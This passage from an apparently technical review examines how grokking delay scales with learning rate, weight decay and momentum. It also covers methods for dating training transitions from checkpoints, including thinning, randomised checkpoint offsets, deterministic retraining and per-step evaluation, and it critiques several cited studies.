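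| λ | T_grok | T_grok · ηλ | Delay since memorisation | Delay · ηλ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12,700 | 1.27 | 12,100 | 1.21 |
| 0.3 | 4,900 | 1.47 | 4,200 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 3,150 | 1.58 | 2,100 | 1.07 |
| 1.0 | 2,100 | 2.10 | 990 | 0.99 |

Over this tenfold range of λ, the delay multiplied by ηλ varies by less than 30%. Part of that variation may come from the measurement schedule. The times listed for ten runs at λ = 1 are all multiples of 200 steps, so an average delay of about 1,000 steps is measured fairly coarsely.

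The learning-rate results fit inverse scaling less well. At λ = 1, T_grok · η rises from 1.7 at a rate of 0.002 to 10.0 at a rate of 0.0001. Cutting the rate by a factor of 20 therefore made grokking happen about 120 times later, consistent with T_grok scaling as η^(−1.6). Truong and colleagues suggest that the learning rate also affects how large the parameters are at memorisation.

### A calibrated clock for AdamW

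A later study by the same group, *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026), found a more regular pattern. It reports exponents of 1.02 ± 0.08 for the learning rate and 1.26 ± 0.21 for weight decay, where the simple clock predicts 1 for both. The group also tracked V after memorisation in 39 runs. Plotted against 2ηλ(t − T_mem), the curves collapsed onto a common exponential decline, but at only 0.24 times the rate that weight decay alone would produce.

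With this factor and the threshold V* calibrated at one setting, their formula predicted the delay in 26 other runs with an average error of 17.7%. The longest delay was 41 times the shortest, so the prediction is useful, but it isn't accurate enough to order two events that are close together. The factor also varied from about 0.18 to 0.37 between architectures, so equal values of ηλ(t − T_mem) don't mean equal progress in different networks.

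Two interventions give stronger evidence that weight decay drives the transition. None of the six networks generalised when weight decay was removed at memorisation or V was held fixed from then on, whereas all three unmodified networks did.

The two studies report different rates of decline in V, about 1.4ηλ per step in the earlier one and about 0.5ηλ in the later one, based on its factor of 0.24. The fitting method may explain some of the difference. The earlier study fitted an exponential that levels off at a constant, while the later one fitted a straight line to ln V, which will give a slower rate if the decline really does level off. The earlier study describes its rate as faster than weight decay because it compares the rate with ηλ. However, weight decay alone should shrink V at 2ηλ, which is faster than both measured rates.

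### Momentum and weight decay

Momentum changes the clock too. It adds a fraction β of the previous update to each new one, so a steady force produces a total movement of

η(1 + β + β² + …) = η/(1 − β)

times that force per step. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, worked out what this means for grokking. If the penalty on large parameters is part of the loss, it passes through the momentum and the delay is proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ). If weight decay acts directly on the parameters, momentum doesn't amplify it and the delay is proportional to 1/(ηλ). With a typical β of 0.9, two runs with the same η and λ could therefore differ tenfold in their delays.

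Kim proved this for linear models trained on all their data at every step. In a modular-addition experiment with a neural network, the delay was nearly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), with a slope of 1.01 on logarithmic axes, where exact proportionality would give 1. The theory doesn't cover Adam or the noise from small batches.

### Why one study found smaller exponents

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted a power law to a much larger sweep and found

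T_grok ∝ η^(−0.50) λ^(−0.64),

along with terms for network width and the fraction of the data used for training. Under this law, doubling both η and λ makes grokking 2.2 times earlier, whereas the simple clock predicts a factor of four. The sweep covered 384 settings of two-hidden-layer networks on modular addition and division, and the fit used the 297 runs that generalised.

Kataria counted T_grok from the start of training, so it includes the time taken to memorise the data. In the earlier table, T_grok falls by a factor of 6 between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1 (an exponent of about −0.78), but the delay after memorisation falls by a factor of about 12 (an exponent of about −1.09). Timing from step 0 could therefore account for much of the small exponent for λ. It explains the exponent for η less well, because a lower learning rate should also slow memorisation.

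The fit also left out 59 runs that hadn't generalised after 150,000 steps. These were most common at low weight decay, and at λ = 0.1 fewer than 60% of runs generalised. Leaving out the slowest runs there makes grokking look less sensitive to λ than it is. Kataria also fitted a survival model that included the unfinished runs. It gave the same direction for each effect, but that doesn't establish the size of the exponents.

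The range of learning rates may also affect the exponent. Kataria used rates from 0.001 to 0.03, while the sweep with the steep exponent of −1.6 ran from 0.0001 to 0.002. Within that sweep, the exponent between the two highest rates was about −1.07. The networks differ too much to be sure, but these results could come from one curve that is steep at low rates and flattens at high ones, where the gradient-flow approximation is less reliable.

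A single exponent is also a rough summary of Kataria's own data. Adding interactions between the settings and a term for the task raised the explained variation from 73% to 82%. The interaction between learning rate and data fraction has a positive coefficient, which Kataria interprets as showing that higher rates help more when data is plentiful. But the learning-rate exponent is negative, so a positive coefficient would normally mean that higher rates help less when data is plentiful.

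### Adam and transitions driven by data

For Adam-type optimizers, it isn't clear that Σ η is the right measure of training time, even without weight decay. Adam divides each gradient component by a running estimate of its typical size. Multiplying the loss by ten would therefore make plain SGD's steps ten times as long but hardly change Adam's. This makes the sum of Adam's learning rates closer to a limit on how far each parameter could have moved than to a time along gradient flow. How much of that movement is progress depends on how consistently the gradients point the same way.

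Adding the √B factor may capture part of this, since it predicted the effect of batch size for Adam as well as SignSGD. Wang, Li and colleagues leave a rigorous treatment of Adam's momentum and running estimates to future work.

The right clock may also differ between newer optimizers. For Muon, which adjusts whole matrices of parameters together, Wang, Liu and Chen chose Σ η² after a short calibration run, and matched runs nearly coincided on that clock. The last 10% of a cosine schedule that decays to zero makes up about 0.003% of total training time measured by Σ η², compared with 0.16% measured by Σ η. A lag spanning that last 10% therefore looks about 50 times smaller, as a share of training, with Σ η² than with Σ η.

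Comparing different optimizers at the same weighted time is even riskier. In the first of the two delay studies, all five AdamW runs generalised at η = 0.001 and λ = 1, while SGD at the same settings never memorised the training data.

Some transitions may depend mainly on the data the model has trained on. If a model learns a rare word after training on enough different passages that contain it, token count could be a better time axis than any sum of learning rates. Kataria's results indirectly support the idea that data matters, since doubling the fraction of examples available for training made grokking happen about four times earlier. But those networks used every available training example at each step, so the result concerns the variety of examples and not how many times the network processed them.

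A direct test would be to train the same model twice on the same text in the same order, with the same batch size but half the learning rate in the second run. If the amount of data seen determines when the transition occurs, it should occur at the same step in both runs. If learning-rate-weighted time determines it, the transition should take twice as many steps in the second run. An exponent of −0.50 for the learning rate, as in Kataria's fit, would mean 1.4 times as many steps, which matches neither prediction.

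## Testing whether a reported order survives finer checkpoints

Some checks on a reported order need only existing measurements, while others need new training runs. The checks on existing measurements are worth doing first, because they often show that those measurements were not enough to establish the order.

### Intervals, axes and bins

The easiest check is to report each boundary as a bracketing interval instead of a single step. If both signals cross their thresholds only once and the intervals don't overlap, the order holds for that run. If the intervals overlap, the order is undetermined, however far apart the two reported dates are. Slope-based and segmentation detectors don't give a bracketing interval, but a researcher can leave out each nearby checkpoint in turn and report how far the boundary moves. That range doesn't strictly limit the true date, but it can show that a boundary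 depends on a single checkpoint.

In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) followed how a text's internal representation moves from layer to layer at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. One of their measures is the share of deep-layer states that fall in the region where trained models settle. Another is an inertia coefficient, which measures how far each layer continues the previous layer's movement. Both change sharply between steps 256 and 512, and the researchers describe the jumps as simultaneous.

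Song and colleagues give the interval and state that no Pythia checkpoint exists inside it, so the data show only that the two changes came less than 256 steps (about 540 million tokens) apart, in either order. They also model the inertia coefficient as an average of two constants, weighted by the share of states. The fit matches the drop but adds little evidence of a common event, because the share is almost zero just before the gap and large just after it. Two free constants would therefore reproduce almost any drop in the same gap.

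Even the interval depends on a judgement about step 0, where 89% of the deep-layer states already lie in the trained region. If the change were dated to the first checkpoint above 50%, it would fall at the start of training. The researchers exclude step 0 because the untrained model's representations are still drifting steadily and only happen to be passing through the region. The exclusion is reasonable, but because the interval depends on it, the rule should be reported with the interval.

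Recomputing the boundaries on several time axes takes little extra work. Steps and log steps are enough for many runs. Learning-rate-weighted time is worth adding if a boundary falls during warm-up or the final decay, and tokens are worth adding if the batch size changes. If two slope-based boundaries swap places between axes, their reported order depends on the axis. An order that stays the same on every axis tested could still depend on checkpoint spacing, because changing the axis adds no checkpoints.

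Regrouping checkpoints has the same limit. Song and colleagues had too little data at each checkpoint to estimate a third quantity, the rate at which nearby representations converge, so they pooled checkpoints into bins. They then repeated the estimate with bins that each spanned a factor of ten in training steps, and again with bins that each spanned a factor of about three. In every version, the rate was near zero before the jump and mostly positive afterwards.

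This test supports the general pattern but can't date the jump more precisely. Its bin from step 100 to step 1,000 combines checkpoints from before and after the jump. The test also doesn't address the two supposedly simultaneous measures, because the researchers estimated those separately at each checkpoint.

### Thinning a dense run

A thinning test uses a run with closely spaced checkpoints to find out what a sparser schedule would have shown. The researcher keeps every mth checkpoint, recomputes both boundaries and repeats this for all m possible starting points.

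Suppose a run has a checkpoint every 100 steps, and changes A and B first show at steps 4,300 and 4,500. Keeping only every tenth checkpoint gives ten possible schedules, one for each starting point. The two that include step 4,300 or 4,400, when A is visible but B isn't, show A leading by 1,000 steps. The other eight show a tie. A researcher who tried only one starting point would probably conclude that the changes were simultaneous, or else overstate the 200-step lead fivefold.

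The test shows how much a sparser study could have missed, but not what would appear between the checkpoints of the dense run. It is also uninformative when one transition leads another by only one checkpoint, because keeping every second checkpoint always turns that lead into a tie for one of the two possible starting points.

Thinning the checkpoints in the induction-head study by Olsson and colleagues would be useful and require no new training. The small models have snapshots every 50 steps, while the large models have only one per doubling of the step count. Thinning the small models' snapshots to match would show how often changes that happened at different times would look simultaneous at that spacing.

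Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, tested how using fewer checkpoints affects a measurement, though not how it affects an order of events. The method collects the parameter updates between checkpoints and finds directions along which many parameters move together. It then ranks these directions by their effect on the model's output. Honarvar trained five small transformers on an induction task for 100,000 steps, saved the parameters every 100 steps and repeated the analysis with fewer of the saved checkpoints.

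| Spacing (steps) | Directions needed for 90% of the effect, on average | Overlap of the top five directions with those at 100-step spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 200 | 2.2 | 0.85 |
| 500 | 2.0 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.53 |

An overlap of 1 means the two sets of directions span the same space, and 0 means they are unrelated. At 1,000-step spacing, the number of important directions is still small, but the directions have changed considerably. A detector that dated a transition by movement along one of them could therefore give a different date on each schedule, beyond the rounding that any coarse schedule causes.

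The table doesn't really support Honarvar's conclusion that the count nearly stabilises, because the largest increase comes in the last refinement, from 200 steps to 100. The paper's more cautious claim, that the count stays small on every schedule tested, is sound. Honarvar didn't analyse every step, which would have meant 100,000 updates per run.

The comparison also changes how much training the updates cover, not just the spacing. Honarvar ranked the directions using the updates that begin at five chosen steps, which cover 500 steps of training in total on the densest schedule and 5,000 on the sparsest. Each thinned schedule used only one starting point, so the results don't show how much the directions depend on which checkpoints remain. Carroll and colleagues' PCA comparison, described earlier, similarly tested a few fixed schedules.

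### Recovering a lag from many runs

The proportions in the thinning example follow from a general formula. Suppose checkpoints come every Δ steps and B follows A by L steps, with L less than Δ. Let x be the number of steps from A to the next checkpoint. If A is equally likely to fall anywhere between two checkpoints, x is spread evenly from 0 to Δ.

B first shows at the same checkpoint as A if it happens before that checkpoint, which means x is at least L. Otherwise B first shows one checkpoint later. Therefore

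P(tie) = (Δ − L)/Δ = 1 − L/Δ  and  P(recorded lag of Δ) = L/Δ.

The average recorded lag is

0 × (1 − L/Δ) + Δ × (L/Δ) = L.

With a true lag of L = 200 steps and a checkpoint spacing of Δ = 1,000, 80% of runs show both transitions at the same checkpoint and 20% show a lag of 1,000 steps. The average is 200 steps, so averaging over many seeds can recover a lag shorter than the checkpoint spacing.

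Estimating the lag precisely can take many runs. Checkpoint spacing alone gives the recorded lag a standard deviation of √(L(Δ − L)), which is 400 steps here. Averaging 16 runs reduces the standard error to 100 steps, and averaging 64 reduces it to 50. With only five runs, the chance that all of them tie is 33%. Halving the spacing to 500 steps reduces the number of runs needed for the same precision by a factor of about 2.7, so a team still planning its training runs will usually do better to save more checkpoints than to add runs.

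The formula works only if the transitions are spread evenly relative to the checkpoints. If A occurs near step 1,300 and B near step 1,500 in every seed, both will first appear at the step 2,000 checkpoint, and the average measured lag will be zero. If they occur near steps 1,900 and 2,100 instead, A will appear to lead by 1,000 steps in every run, and adding seeds won't correct the error in either case.

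This is a realistic problem, since Aoyama and colleagues found that the time at which induction heads emerged varied by only 2% to 16% between seeds. The PolyPythias runs all share Pythia's checkpoint schedule, so with variation that small, most early transitions would each fall between the same two checkpoints in every run.

Teams that train their own models can avoid the problem by shifting the whole checkpoint schedule by a random amount between 0 and Δ in each run. The average is then correct even if every seed makes its transitions at the same steps. On a logarithmic schedule, they can multiply the checkpoint steps by a random factor instead and average the logarithm of the ratio between transition times. With checkpoints at doublings, two transitions a factor of 1.2 apart first appear at the same checkpoint about 74% of the time, but the average still recovers the factor of 1.2.

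If the true lag differs between runs, the method recovers its average, which can be misleading. For example, if A leads by 200 steps in half the runs and B leads by 200 in the other half, the average will be near zero, as it would be if the changes always coincided. The untied runs distinguish the two cases, because some show A first and others show B first. Researchers should therefore report how many runs each change leads in, as well as the average lag.

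### Retraining to fill a gap

If the existing checkpoints don't settle the order, the researcher can train again and save more checkpoints in the gap where both changes occurred. In the first section's example, the changes occur at steps 1,300 and 1,700 and the checkpoints are at steps 1,000 and 2,000, so one new checkpoint at step 1,500 would settle the order. If both changes fell in the same half of the gap, the researcher could add a checkpoint in the middle of that half, and continue halving until a checkpoint separated them.

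Rematerialisation provides finer checkpoints with little storage. The researcher first trains the model while logging only quantities that take few resources to record, then chooses the steps of interest, retrains from the same random seed and saves the model only at those steps. If training is fully deterministic, the second run passes through exactly the same parameters as the first.

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* used this procedure on small transformers learning addition modulo 97. Its main cohort had 20 runs of 30,000 steps. Every 100 steps, the first pass recorded the losses, accuracies, weight norm and a hash of the model (a short fingerprint that changes if any parameter changes). A fixed rule selected 145 of the roughly 6,000 recorded points, and a second pass saved the model only at those points.

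At each saved point, the program compared the hash, training loss and weight norm with those from the first pass and stopped the run if any of them differed. This procedure was meant to choose comparable checkpoints for another experiment, but it would also work for dating a transition. A compute-heavy measure such as the LLC could then be computed only where it might settle the order of transitions.

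Repeating a run exactly takes some care, even on the single workstation GPU used for this work. The study set the software to use deterministic calculations and to stop if a calculation had no deterministic version. It also repeated some continuations from saved checkpoints and required the parameters, optimizer state and raw outputs to match bit for bit. Comparing only accuracy would not have been enough, because two runs that have diverged can still have the same rounded accuracy.

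Large runs break this procedure because the results of computer arithmetic can depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. A large training run adds up gradients across many processors, and the order of addition can vary with timing, hardware and software version. The resulting differences are tiny but can grow over later steps. Restarting after a hardware failure also changes the run unless the program exactly restores the optimizer state, the random-number generators and the position in the data.

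Honarvar's replay of a 13,472-parameter transformer reproduced every recorded parameter exactly, but the paper doesn't claim bit-for-bit reproducibility across different hardware. For an image model with about 730,000 parameters, the replay had to match only summary measurements of the original run. Matching these is good evidence that the training was similar, but it doesn't guarantee that a transition occurs at the same step.

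Researchers can still use an inexact re-run to test the order if they measure both signals in it. They can then treat it as a separate training run, in which one signal may lead or the two may tie. Combining one signal's transition time from the original run with the other's from the re-run could give the wrong order. For example, one of Xu's dense grokking re-runs grokked 500 steps later than the original, which is enough to reverse a short lead.

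Retraining takes the least compute for early transitions. The first 1,000 steps are only 0.7% of a Pythia run, whereas filling a gap near the end means repeating almost the whole run or resuming from a checkpoint that includes the optimizer state.

### Evaluating after every step

Measuring after every parameter update is the finest possible schedule and removes the bracketing problem, but it is usually practical only for a short run or window. Honarvar's 101 checkpoints of Pythia-70M take up about 28.5 gigabytes, and saving all 143,000 steps would take about 40 terabytes. Measuring the model during training avoids that storage, but the researcher has to choose the measurements in advance.

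Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured every step of a short fine-tuning run, in which an already trained model learns from a small new dataset. They gave the 360-million-parameter SmolLM ten sentences whose correct final word has a close competitor, such as "longing" and "yearning". Their score for each sentence is

Φ = Σ pᵢ (G²ᵢg − G²ᵢc),

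where pᵢ is the model's probability for token i, and Gᵢg and Gᵢc are the similarities between token i's embedding (its vector in the model) and those of the correct word and the competitor. A positive score favours the correct word.

The ratio of the largest one-step change in Φ to the average one-step change over 50 steps helps separate jumps from gradual drift. The ratio was 33.7 for "longing", so about two-thirds of its total movement came in a single step. For "purpose" it was 4.3, so the largest step accounted for about 9% of the movement.

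This result depended on evaluating at every step, because the two scores became positive at steps 9 and 10. By the formula for ties, measuring every ten steps would give them the same date 90% of the time. It would also hide most of the difference in shape, because with five intervals the ratio can't exceed 5.

Measuring after every step also lets a researcher match a change to the data that came just before it. Each step trained on one sentence, in a fixed order. The "longing" score changed sign at step 9 and the "purpose" score at step 10, but neither step trained on the corresponding sentence. One measurement per pass through the data couldn't have shown this.

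Prakash and Dontabhaktuni conclude that the jumps arise only when the model converts its raw scores, called logits, into probabilities, but this is doubtful. At the jump for "longing", the correct word's probability rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which requires its logit to gain about 2.9 relative to the other tokens combined. The difference they measured between the two words' logits grew by only 0.009, but their measure scales every embedding to the same length, so it isn't the difference between the model's actual logits. Recording the actual logits at every step would be a better test.

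The size of the reported jump also needs checking. The similarity between "longing" and "yearning" is 0.847, so by its formula Φ cannot exceed √(1 − 0.847²), or 0.53, but the paper reports 0.95 after the jump. If all the scores were too large by the same factor, the shape ratios would be unaffected, but the mismatch makes those ratios less certain.

Whether a change happens in one step also depends on the size of the steps. Raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00003 turned the gradual change for "purpose" into a sharp one. Step-level evaluation can show that a change took one update, but a smaller learning rate might have spread the same change over several.

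### More checkpoints or better estimates

For some detectors, measuring checkpoints takes more resources than storing them. Hoogland and colleagues needed about 200 GPU-hours to estimate the LLC across the checkpoints of one run, although the model had only about 3 million parameters. At each checkpoint they averaged 20 chains, each a 200-step random exploration of nearby parameters. Doubling the number of checkpoints at the same quality would take about 400 GPU-hours.

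The additional runs used fewer chains and took about 2 TPU-hours each. The resulting estimates were good enough for the first four stages, but perhaps too noisy for the late splits described earlier.

With a fixed budget, using more closely spaced checkpoints leaves fewer chains for each one. If the chains are independent, the error of an estimate is proportional to 1/√(number of chains). Suppose a single chain has an error of 4, and the budget allows 20 chains per 1,000 steps. The table compares a gradual LLC rise of 20 units over 2,000 steps with a sudden jump of the same size.

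| Spacing (steps) | Chains per checkpoint | Error in the difference between neighbours | Gradual rise between neighbours | Sudden jump between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.3 | 10 | 20 |
| 200 | 4 | 2.8 | 2 | 20 |
| 100 | 2 | 4.0 | 1 | 20 |
| 50 | 1 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 20 |

Closer checkpoints help locate the sudden jump. At 100-step spacing, the jump is still five times the measurement error, and the interval that brackets it is a tenth as wide as at 1,000-step spacing. For the gradual rise, closer spacing soon makes the change between neighbouring checkpoints smaller than the noise. A slope-based detector does especially badly, because it divides a noisier difference by a shorter gap. With a fixed evaluation budget, halving the spacing multiplies the error in the slope by about 2.8.

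Fitting one curve through all the readings recovers most of the precision lost when the transition is gradual, since ten estimates from two chains each use as much sampling in total as one estimate from 20 chains. But the date is then only about as precise as before, so the extra checkpoints add little. Reusing the same random numbers at every checkpoint, as Hoogland and colleagues do, can cancel some of the error in comparing neighbouring checkpoints, but it doesn't remove an error that all the estimates share.

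Repeating the measurement at a few checkpoints shows which case applies. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) includes this test in a study of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. The profile of a Python construct, such as a "for" loop, records how strongly each neuron responds to it. Wilam generated two sets of prompts for every construct and used the distance between their profiles as the unit of noise. If a profile changes by less than one unit between neighbouring checkpoints, a transition cannot be dated to that interval.

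Early in training, the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart. The median profile moved 8.56 units between the first two checkpoints in this period and 3.56 units between the last two. Wilam therefore dates changes only to the 1,000-step spacing, but concludes that the measurement could resolve changes at a finer spacing. If the profile moved steadily at the later rate, it would take about 280 steps to move one unit, so checkpoints much closer together than that would add little without better estimates.

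The unit of noise is approximate because the two prompt sets share the same code examples, so it leaves out the variation that different examples would cause. However, every checkpoint is tested on the same prompts, which should cancel some of the error when comparing neighbouring checkpoints. The 1,000-step resolution also applies only to the first 84 billion tokens, about 4% of pretraining. After that, each checkpoint has roughly 25% more training steps than the one before, so the first gap is about 5,000 steps.
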